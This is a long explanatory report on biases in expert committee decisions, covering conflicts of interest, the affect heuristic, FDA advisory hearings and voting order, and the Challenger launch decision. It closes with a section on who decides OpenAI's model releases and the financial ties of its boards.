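| Remedy | Interests | Judgements and reports | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning reviewers, paying them centrally, checking their work and rewarding accuracy | Plants lost control over auditors' jobs and pay | False reports fell by about 80% in a randomised trial | Pollution fell, but compliance did not rise significantly |
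| Disclosure while people can still avoid the conflict | The share accepting a conflict roughly halved in two experiments | Advice became less biased | Little beyond small-stakes experiments |
| Excluding members with conflicts | Conflicts among FDA advisers seem to have fallen | Expertise fell and approval votes rose, for unclear reasons | No evidence on whether committees endorsed fewer harmful drugs |
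| Disclosing a conflict the person keeps | No change | Advice usually became more biased in experiments, depending on norms | No evidence from committees |

The second and third places are debatable. The disclosure experiments establish cause, but they used sums of $5 and $10. The evidence on exclusion comes from real committees, but it can't separate the law's effect from other changes after 2007. Disclosure where a member announces a tie and then votes anyway belongs at the bottom, though many committees rely on it. The rise from 55% to 80% in the share of conflicted IRB members who always disclose is therefore weak evidence that their boards make better decisions.

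Researchers could answer some of the open questions about excluding advisers without a new trial. FDA has records of which advisers it excluded and which drugs later had serious safety problems. If researchers accounted for the possibility that the less conflicted committees may have received easier cases, comparing the drugs endorsed before and after 2007 would show whether those committees endorsed more harmful ones.

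## How liking a technology lowers its perceived risk

A committee member with no money, friends or past decisions at stake may still find a new technology thrilling or frightening. These feelings matter because people tend to think that things they like are safe. But a committee that recused everyone with such feelings would lose most of the people who understand the technology.

In surveys, people tend to rate riskier technologies as less useful. They rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as useful and safe. Yet among technologies that stay in use, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because people usually ban or abandon a risky technology that does little good but may keep a very useful one for decades. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the survey pattern to people's general attitude to each technology.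 Those who liked a technology judged its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from one overall feeling about it, instead of working out each separately. This affect heuristic resembles the halo effect that made reviewers think better of a laureate's data. Another possible explanation is that people asked how risky a technology is weigh its good and bad sides and report the balance. Their risk ratings would then fall as their benefit ratings rose, even if feelings played no part.

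### Five seconds to answer

Consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing good against bad, so Finucane and colleagues expected that if feelings caused the link between risk and benefit ratings, time pressure would strengthen it. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 technologies and activities on 7-point scales. They gave 28 of the students about five seconds for each answer and let the other 26 take as long as they liked.

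The most informative results come from comparing different students' ratings of the same item. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who thought the item was more beneficial always thought it was less risky.

| Item | Five seconds | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Pesticides | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
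| Nuclear power | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

When students had time to think, the link nearly disappeared for most items. That is encouraging for committees, which usually have time to think. But the groups were small, and a second analysis gave a less clear result. Within each student's own ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. Chance could explain that difference (two-sided p ≈ 0.11). A negative correlation within one person's ratings is also not necessarily a mistake, since some things really are both dangerous and useless.

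### Reading about benefits, then rating risks

The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Finucane and colleagues gave 219 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each group's texts described either the benefits or the risks, as either high or low, and didn't mention the other. One text on nuclear power covered only its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits.

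The rating that the text didn't address moved in the predicted direction in 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology. Individual students were less consistent. The text changed the rating it addressed in the intended direction in about half the cases. Of those cases, the student's other rating moved as predicted in 45%, moved the opposite way in 23%, and stayed the same in the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after registering their plans. They used the same texts and technologies but a better statistical method, which accounted for each person giving several answers. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment.

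| What people read | What they had read nothing about | Average change in that rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. The exception was that people who read that a technology had little benefit did not judge it riskier. Both exceptions in the original experiment also came from low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning a benefit is small may stir little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. On a committee, a proposer who describes the benefits enthusiastically could therefore make a technology seem safer, while a critic who calls the benefits small would not make it seem more dangerous.

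Neither experiment shows that feelings caused the change. Efendic and colleagues note that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. People might also infer, for example, that a well-run power plant is probably both reliable and safe. In that case, asking a committee to stay calm would not help, because its members would be reasoning, though from thin evidence. The size of the effect on a committee is also hard to estimate, because members read far more than a paragraph, and usually about both sides.

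### Toxicologists and other specialists

Expertise does not seem to fully prevent this effect. In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2004), Slovic and three colleagues described a survey of British toxicologists, whose work involves telling harmful doses from harmless ones. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All the risks should have been low, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse. The median correlation between the two sets of judgments was −0.50.

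Some of this pattern may have come from knowledge rather than feeling. A toxicologist might rate benzene as bad because it causes cancer and also believe that no dose of a carcinogen is completely safe. But such knowledge would not easily explain why nearly everyone showed the pattern.

Familiarity with the specific technology may help more than general training. Yoav Ganzach found in 2000 that people judging unfamiliar investments expected the good ones to offer both high returns and low risk. When they knew the investments, they recognised that higher returns usually come with higher risk. Committees that review new technology are usually judging something unfamiliar, because nobody has had time to get to know it.

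There is very little evidence from working committees. *What Can We Learn from Patient Input at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* (Rand and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) discusses an analysis of FDA committees that considered new uses for drugs already on sale. Clinical experience with a drug influenced how much risk members would accept. A doctor who has prescribed a drug for years may know its side effects well, or may just have grown comfortable with it. Nobody seems to have measured how committee members feel about a technology and compared that with their estimates of its risk.

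### Patients at FDA hearings

FDA committees hear some of the strongest feelings about a drug in the open public hearing, when patients, doctors and campaigners can speak. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 about new drugs or new uses for existing ones. The committees heard 1,481 testimonies, almost ten for each meeting with speakers. According to HealthDay (2025), 82% of speakers supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% were neutral. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, 99% were in favour. The only group in which most speakers opposed approval was public health advocates from organisations not devoted to a particular disease, at 72%.

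Leah Rand, who led the study, wonders in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) whether patients with bad experiences are missing from the hearings. Most patients cannot afford to travel to suburban Maryland on a weekday, so sponsors often pay for their flights, one of the financial ties associated with favourable testimony. Patients who left a trial because of side effects have less reason to attend.

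Such a selected group can be sincere and still mislead a committee. Suppose 300 people take a useless drug in a trial and 60 of them happen to get better. All 60 can truthfully say that they improved on the drug, and the sponsor needs only about ten of them for a hearing. The sponsor could find ten such people whether or not the drug works, so their improvement is almost no evidence that it does.

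The most direct comparison of testimony with votes is *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?*, an article by 3D Communications, a consultancy that advises sponsors. It covers 193 meetings on new drugs and devices from 2007 to 2014. Committees voted for approval 79% of the time when most speakers were in favour and 50% of the time when most were against, an odds ratio of 3.7. The ratio of 11.3 at the start of the article covers only the four committees that met most often. The analysis did not adjust for product quality. A drug that works well should lead to both happier patients and more yes votes, so the result is weak evidence that speakers change members' minds. In the firm's 2012 survey, about 77% of members said public comments could influence their vote in some way.

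Evidence about FDA's own decisions is even less direct. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, summarise an analysis of 376 meetings that found no association between speakers' support and whether FDA departed from its committee's advice. This does not rule out an influence on the committee, because the committee and FDA would still agree if speakers swayed the members and FDA then followed their advice.

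Patients may have more influence on FDA than on its advisers. In 2016 FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after patients advocated strongly for it and the committee voted against it. After the committee rejected the evidence for aducanumab, patient groups held a "listening session" with FDA's leaders. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, the head of FDA's Office of New Drugs then said the agency had heard that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty". But FDA had other reasons too. The official who overruled the scientific reviewers on eteplirsen had worried that rejecting the drug could threaten the manufacturer's finances.

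Patients' willingness to accept uncertainty is relevant evidence. They know which symptoms are hardest to live with, whether a side effect is bearable, and how large a risk they would take for a small improvement. This knowledge helps a committee judge how harmful a false approval or a false rejection would be. It helps little in estimating the chance that the drug works, which a controlled trial measures far better. No regulatory or ethical guidance specifies how committees should use testimony, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Ethics and Effects of Individual Patient Testimonies in Public Health Decision Making*.

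Since 2013, the FDA has also gathered what patients know by holding meetings about particular diseases, where patients describe their worst symptoms and the drawbacks of their current treatments. No drug is up for a vote at these meetings, so a sponsor has less reason to choose the speakers.

Rand told the Harvard Gazette that her study could not link testimony to votes, and her team is interviewing committee members about whether testimony influences them. Members may not know, just as doctors underestimated the effect of gifts. A committee could find out more by having members record provisional votes immediately before and after the hearing.

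### Dread and false rejection

Feelings can also lead a committee to refuse something it should approve. In Efendic and colleagues' replication, the texts about high risk had the largest effect, lowering the rating of benefits by a full point. The nuclear power text described Chernobyl, plutonium and waste that would need guarding for thousands of years, though none of these reduces the amount of electricity a power plant produces.

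Feelings about a technology can change a decision even when their effect on the risk estimate or the benefit estimate would be too small to do so alone. Suppose a committee applies the 1% risk limit from the earlier examples to a proposal whose true risk is 3%. A member who loves the technology estimates the risk at half its true value, or 1.5%. The same member also overestimates the benefit by a factor of two, which doubles what would seem to be lost by refusing and raises the limit to about 2%. Either mistake alone would still lead to a refusal, but the two together lead to approval. Dread has the opposite effect. If the true risk is 0.4%, a member who doubles the risk estimate and halves the benefit estimate will compare 0.8% with a limit of about 0.5% and refuse a proposal that should be approved.

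Public testimony can push in this direction too. In *Regulatory scripting*, White, Leiter and colleagues (2023) studied 19 FDA meetings about the safety of implants already in use, including breast implants, surgical mesh and metal hips. Patients and their advocates were among the speakers most likely to ask for the strictest measures, such as recalls, and they had less time to speak than researchers, companies and FDA staff. The selection here is the reverse, because people whose implants have caused no trouble have little reason to attend. The speakers may still be right, since a rare but severe injury can justify a recall even if most patients are happy.

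There seems to be no study showing that dread led a real committee to wrongly reject a technology. Such a study would be hard to do, because once a committee has rejected a technology, there is rarely a chance to find out whether it was safe.

### Scoring risk and benefit separately

Some committees answer a single question that combines risk and benefit. For example, FDA's cancer-drug advisers have voted on whether a drug "has a favorable risk-benefit profile", according to *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. A member who likes the drug can vote yes without deciding how dangerous it is. Scoring risk and benefit separately would at least require the member to estimate the risk.

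FDA staff already record a drug's benefits and risks separately. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission*, describe the agency's Benefit–Risk Framework, a table with separate rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the new drug's benefits and its risks. In each row, reviewers write the evidence in one column and their conclusions in another, which makes it easier to see where a judgement goes beyond the evidence. However, Eggers and colleagues report no test of whether the framework makes estimates of risk less dependent on estimates of benefit.

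They do describe a case in which a more detailed exercise affected a decision. In 2019 the FDA was considering a wider use for ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots. A first assessment suggested that harms such as major bleeding would outnumber the heart attacks and strokes prevented. Specialist staff then had the reviewers weight each outcome by its clinical importance. This led the reviewers to re-examine some uncertainties and supported a more confident decision to approve. The weighting may have corrected a crude count of harms, but the reviewers' greater confidence doesn't show that their decision was right.

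Finucane and colleagues' experiments suggest that scoring risk and benefit separately is not enough to keep the two judgments independent. Students rated every item on one scale before starting the other, yet they still tended to rate the items they considered more beneficial as less risky. This link was weaker when students had no time limit, so unhurried scoring may help more.

A stronger version would have different people score risk and benefit. The risk reviewers would not see the proposer's case for the benefits, given the finding that reading about benefits lowers judged risk. They would still know what the technology was for, though, and might become too cautious if they never saw what would be lost by refusing it. Someone would also have to combine the two scores, and their feelings about the technology could affect the result.

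This remedy appears to be untested on committees, although a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take proposals for technologies whose safety records are known, remove the section on benefits from half the copies, and assign the copies to reviewers at random. They could then check which group's risk scores came closer to those records.

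## How discussion and voting order change a committee's decision

Most of the biases described so far affect one reviewer at a time, but a committee combines the judgements of several people. Combining judgements can cancel out individual errors or multiply them, depending mainly on whether members make the same mistakes.

### Seven votes

Suppose a seven-member committee decides by majority vote, and each member is right 70% of the time. If the members judge independently, the committee is wrong only when at least four of them are wrong about the same proposal, which happens 12.6% of the time. One member deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time.

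Now suppose that some members copy a respected colleague, who is also right 70% of the time, instead of forming their own view.

| Members who copy the colleague | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| One | 16.3% |
| Two | 23.4% |
| Three | 30% |

With three copiers, the colleague controls four votes out of seven, so the committee is no better than that one person.

Copying makes more sense if the colleague is a better judge, but the colleague has to be much better. If he or she is right 90% of the time and three others copy, the committee is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 8.9% if all seven vote independently.

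A bias that every member shares, such as admiration for a famous proposer, does more damage, even if members don't copy each other. Voting rules can discourage copying, but they can't correct an error that members already have before the meeting or pick up from the same presentation.

### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another around the table. In 1999, when the chairman asked one member to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx, the member replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. Each member then states their vote for the record and can explain it.

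Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, describe the reasons for the change. The FDA said that early votes might influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Critics already suspected that conformity among advisers helped drug companies, and the high share of unanimous and lopsided votes had made them more suspicious.

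Voting aloud had another problem, which Urfalino and Costa think mattered at least as much. Members could attach conditions to their votes and so answer a different question from the one the FDA had asked. In 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx's benefits and risks justified selling it again. But four of the 17 had said yes only with restrictions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the vote would have been 13 to 15. Members can't attach conditions when they vote by pressing a button, and in the meetings Urfalino and Costa studied, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1% after the change.

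### How far earlier votes swayed later ones

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the FDA's change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how much its advisers had copied one another. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at once. That drop could have other causes, such as harder cases, so they built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own reading of the evidence and others also consider earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to measure how often members agree without seeing one another's votes, then used the exact order of yes and no votes under sequential voting to estimate how much members copied.

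About half of the members took earlier votes into account, but doing so changed only about 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one vote per question on a panel of eleven. This still made committees look much more certain than they were. In a simulation of drugs equally likely to deserve a yes or a no, copying earlier votes raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%). This is unfortunate because the FDA often brings in temporary members for their knowledge of a particular disease or drug.

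Most of the agreement was probably genuine, however. Urfalino and Costa compared 38 votes before the change with 83 after it. Unanimity became less common, but the share of votes in which at least three-quarters of members agreed barely changed, from 69% to 71%. The new system seems to have made it easier for an occasional member to dissent, without dividing committees that had been united.

Simultaneous voting may also have improved the discussion beforehand, because members who can't hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting need to ask questions earlier. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, an analysis of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that after the switch to simultaneous voting, members directed 9.9% of questions to one another by name, up from 8.0%, and shared speaking time more equally. Their discussions also covered a wider range of subjects,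 judging by how far the words in the transcripts differed in meaning. The analysis attributes about half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions.

The same analysis suggests that committees gave better advice under the new system. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 later left the market over safety or effectiveness under the old system, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among those approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of 43 later received one under the old system, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one.

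But the newer drugs had been on sale for less time, so fewer of their problems had been discovered. After the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimated reduction was 94%, which is hard to believe when it is based on 20 warnings. The voting change also came within weeks of the law that tightened FDA's rules on conflicts of interest. The researchers adjusted for members' conflicts, but every committee switched at the same time, so they had no comparison group.

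The order in which members speak can still affect how they influence one another. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have won others over, leaving later speakers who disagreed in the minority. But when a large machine-learning conference varied who opened the discussion of 1,544 papers, the opener's opinion had no detectable effect on which papers were accepted.

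### Experts who saw other reviewers' scores

Newham and Midjord had to infer influence from voting patterns, but Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues could observe it directly in *Social Influence among Experts*. They recruited 277 medical school faculty members to review 47 research proposals online and score them from 1 to 8. Each reviewer then saw a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, that were all either higher or lower than their own.

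Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of cases, and in all but one of these they moved towards the invented scores. Nobody changed a score in a control group that could revise without seeing other scores. Most changes were one point, but together the changes would have replaced four of the six top-ranked proposals. The real awards used the original scores. Nobody knew who the other reviewers were, so the desire to please a colleague can't explain the changes. In a real meeting, that desire could add to the effect.

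Reviewers changed middling scores about half the time, and whether the other scores were higher or lower made no clear difference. But they lowered 64% of very high scores and raised only 24% of very low ones. This makes it harder to rescue a proposal that one reviewer strongly dislikes than to sink one that a reviewer strongly favors.

The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores 24 percentage points less often than the others. Such reviewers pull the final average towards their own view by keeping their scores, even when everyone is anonymous. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to justify their revising less, because their original scores were about as far from other reviewers' scores as anyone else's. Women revised about 13 percentage points more often than men, although their original scores were no further from the consensus.

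Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, reported two experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Seeing lower scores also led them to look for weaknesses. The two papers come from largely the same team and probably share one experiment, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

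Lane and colleagues worry that this asymmetry makes funders too cautious about novel research. A committee reviewing something hazardous might welcome the extra caution, since its false approvals do more harm, but a low score justifies caution only if the person who gave it noticed a real problem. Reviewers in these experiments became more critical in response to made-up scores.

### Agreement is not accuracy

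Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017), in *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, had four mock panels of experienced NIH reviewers judge the same pool of real grant applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other because each had reached its own consensus. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues found in *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals* (2012) that two Finnish panels were no more consistent with each other after discussion than if they had averaged their members' scores.

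A panel's agreement may therefore reflect the influence of whoever happened to be on it. But these experiments measured how consistently panels agreed with each other, not whether they chose better research. If discussion revealed a fatal flaw to only one panel, that panel would be right to disagree with the others.

Discussion is probably most useful when members can question people who know more than they do. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modeled members of FDA committees from 2007 to 2020 as learning from answers by FDA staff and the sponsor. In the model, halving or eliminating question time generally made correct recommendations much less likely. The model leaves out private knowledge that members could share with one another, so it shows the value of questioning presenters, not of debate among members.

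### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's managers reversed that recommendation that night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

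The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the meeting, a conference call between Thiokol and two NASA centres. One NASA manager said Thiokol's recommendation to delay the launch appalled him. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote.

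Rank determined whose opinion counted when Thiokol decided whether to support the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that the company's management had gone against its engineers and recommended launching to accommodate a major customer. If everyone in the room had voted, the original recommendation against launching would probably have stood.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Boisjoly told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Suppose they had thought there was a 20% chance of disaster. That is far above the 1% limit used in earlier examples, but nobody can prove that a rocket will fail when it will probably work. A committee can therefore reverse its decision without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

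The engineers also presented their evidence poorly. Their charts showed seal damage on both cold and warm launches but left out the launches without damage, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission found damage on only four of 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that. A colleague's question about the undamaged flights might have helped the engineers' case more than another vote.

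In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that the managers broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers at both organisations had seen damaged seals return from successful flights and had come to accept the damage as normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. NASA also expected engineers to support their recommendations with numbers, and by that standard Thiokol's case was weak.

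Vaughan's account makes pressure from above a less complete explanation, because the engineers themselves had helped approve earlier flights, but it does not explain away their exclusion from the final vote. Thiokol mainly needed to protect its engineers' votes if the commission is right, but if Vaughan is right, it also needed someone who had not spent years getting used to damaged seals.

### Scores, votes and written reasons

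Writing down a score before the meeting takes little effort, preserves each member's independent judgement, and lets the chair see later how far the discussion moved people. But members should probably not announce these scores at the start. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences first paid less attention to the information that followed. On NIH panels, however, the reviewers assigned to an application announce their preliminary scores before the panel discusses it. It would be safer to share the evidence and reasons first and keep the scores private until the final vote.

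Simultaneous voting has the best evidence from real committees, although the evidence is stronger that it reduces copying than that it leads to safer decisions. It may help less when members work for one another, because an employee who has to reveal a vote afterwards may still fear the boss's reaction. A secret ballot would help that employee. Drawing on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Urfalino and Costa point out that a secret ballot would not reduce the bias of a member who owns shares in the company, because that member gains from approval whether or not anyone sees the vote. Secrecy would only make the bias harder to spot. The FDA keeps votes public because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

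Asking members to record their reasons is often less demanding than it sounds. Urfalino and Costa found that many FDA advisers gave no reason when they voted aloud, and others mentioned a single point without explaining why it outweighed the rest. Requiring reasons may not improve members' judgment, since the benefit of holding people accountable for their reasoning did not replicate in research on failing projects. A written record is more clearly useful for passing on dissent. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected.

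### Devil's advocates and imagined failures

A committee that agrees too easily can ask one member to act as devil's advocate and argue the other side. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which someone sincerely disagreed. People produced more and better solutions with sincere dissent than with any of three versions of the assigned role. People may dismiss an objection more easily when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

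The experiment used small laboratory groups and measured the ideas people came up with, not whether they made the right decision. An assigned critic may still be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. But a committee that can choose its members would do better to include someone who already has doubts. The aducanumab panel lost such a person when the FDA removed David Knopman over his conflict of interest.

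In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, each member imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. Nobody has to volunteer as the dissenter, because everyone has the same task. Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the 1989 experiments he cites, by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, measured how many reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

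In a study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), students evaluating a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it after a premortem than after listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence helps if the plan is bad, but it could also lead a committee to reject a good one. Researchers could find out which happens more often by having committees run premortems on old proposals whose outcomes the researchers know but the members don't.

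## Who decides on AI releases and what they stand to gain or lose

An AI model's builders, its testers and the person who decides whether to release it usually work for the same company. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it makes release decisions, and several events in 2026 strained that process.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out the steps for reviewing a new model before release. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal board, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High or Critical. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards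 inadequate and suggest others.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. He also appoints the group's members, to one-year terms that he can renew, and its chair, who makes its final decisions. The members therefore owe their seats to the person whose plans they review. He can also decide without the group, as the framework expressly denies it the power to "filibuster". The group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

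OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can overrule the chief executive. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and would have the authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee now belongs to the foundation's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

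The same agreement requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by members of two advocacy groups, calls this the most important concession the states won. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee can block.

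OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company does not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the written justification. The document refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the older framework, partly because it does not give the advisory group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The omission matters because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the state's law.

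### Customers, shareholders and the foundation's own fortune

Altman is the only OpenAI director who works for the company, but other directors also have commercial interests in it. Not For Private Gain lists ties for six of the ten people who sat on the foundation's board in early September 2026. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

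These ties differ from those of the FDA advisers who leaned towards a drug's sponsor, because a consultant receives money from the sponsor, whereas a customer pays OpenAI. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models would like better ones soon, but an unsafe model could also hurt it. The data-centre fund simply gains if companies keep building and using larger models. Nobody outside the board can tell whether these ties have changed a decision, and Not For Private Gain claims only that they could affect directors' judgement.

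The foundation also has money at stake. It held 26% of the company after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain values that stake at close to $200 billion today. If a halted release cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its directors might reasonably believe this money would do a lot of good, so even a director who seeks no personal gain could have a reason to avoid a costly delay.

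| Who | Part in a release decision | Known stake | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive controls their seats | Members' shareholdings |
| Chief executive | Decides | Runs the company and invests in its partners and suppliers | How often he has rejected the group's advice |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require changes or halt a release | At least one member named in 2024 runs a customer | Most details of when and why it has stepped in |
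| Foundation board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Most members also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns shares | How directors handle their two sets of duties |

A financial stake can change a decision even if everyone estimates the risk correctly. The 1% risk limit in earlier examples assumes that a false approval does 99 times as much harm as a false rejection. Suppose the company suffers all the harm from wrongly holding a model back but only a tenth (an invented figure) of the harm from wrongly releasing one, because the rest falls on other people. A false approval then does the company 9.9 times as much harm as a false rejection, so its own risk limit is 1 / (9.9 + 1), or about 9%. Releasing a model with a 5% risk would be a good bet for the company even though it would be a very bad one for everyone else. The duty to consider only the mission is meant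 to close this gap, but it works only if directors can set aside the company's interests when they are also responsible for its business.

The foundation and the company have nearly identical boards. Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. If the committee halted a release, most of the foundation's directors would have to defend that decision on one board and deal with its cost on the other.

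### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The restructuring agreements gave the foundation until late October to have a second director who sits only on its own board, and his appointment appears to meet that requirement. If the four committee members OpenAI named in 2024 still serve, two of the five members now have no seat on the company's board.

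Christiano knows the subject unusually well. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make AI systems act as people intend, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He has also warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so any doubts he raises are likely to be sincere, unlike those of an assigned devil's advocate.

He also used to work for the proposer, OpenAI, where he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI's models still rely heavily on that work, so he may judge its weaknesses more leniently than an outsider would, or notice them sooner. The foundation's announcement does not mention whether he owns OpenAI shares.

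Christiano is keeping his post as an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. This protects the government from a conflict of interest, but the center loses his help on the work he was best qualified to do.

### Two formal delays

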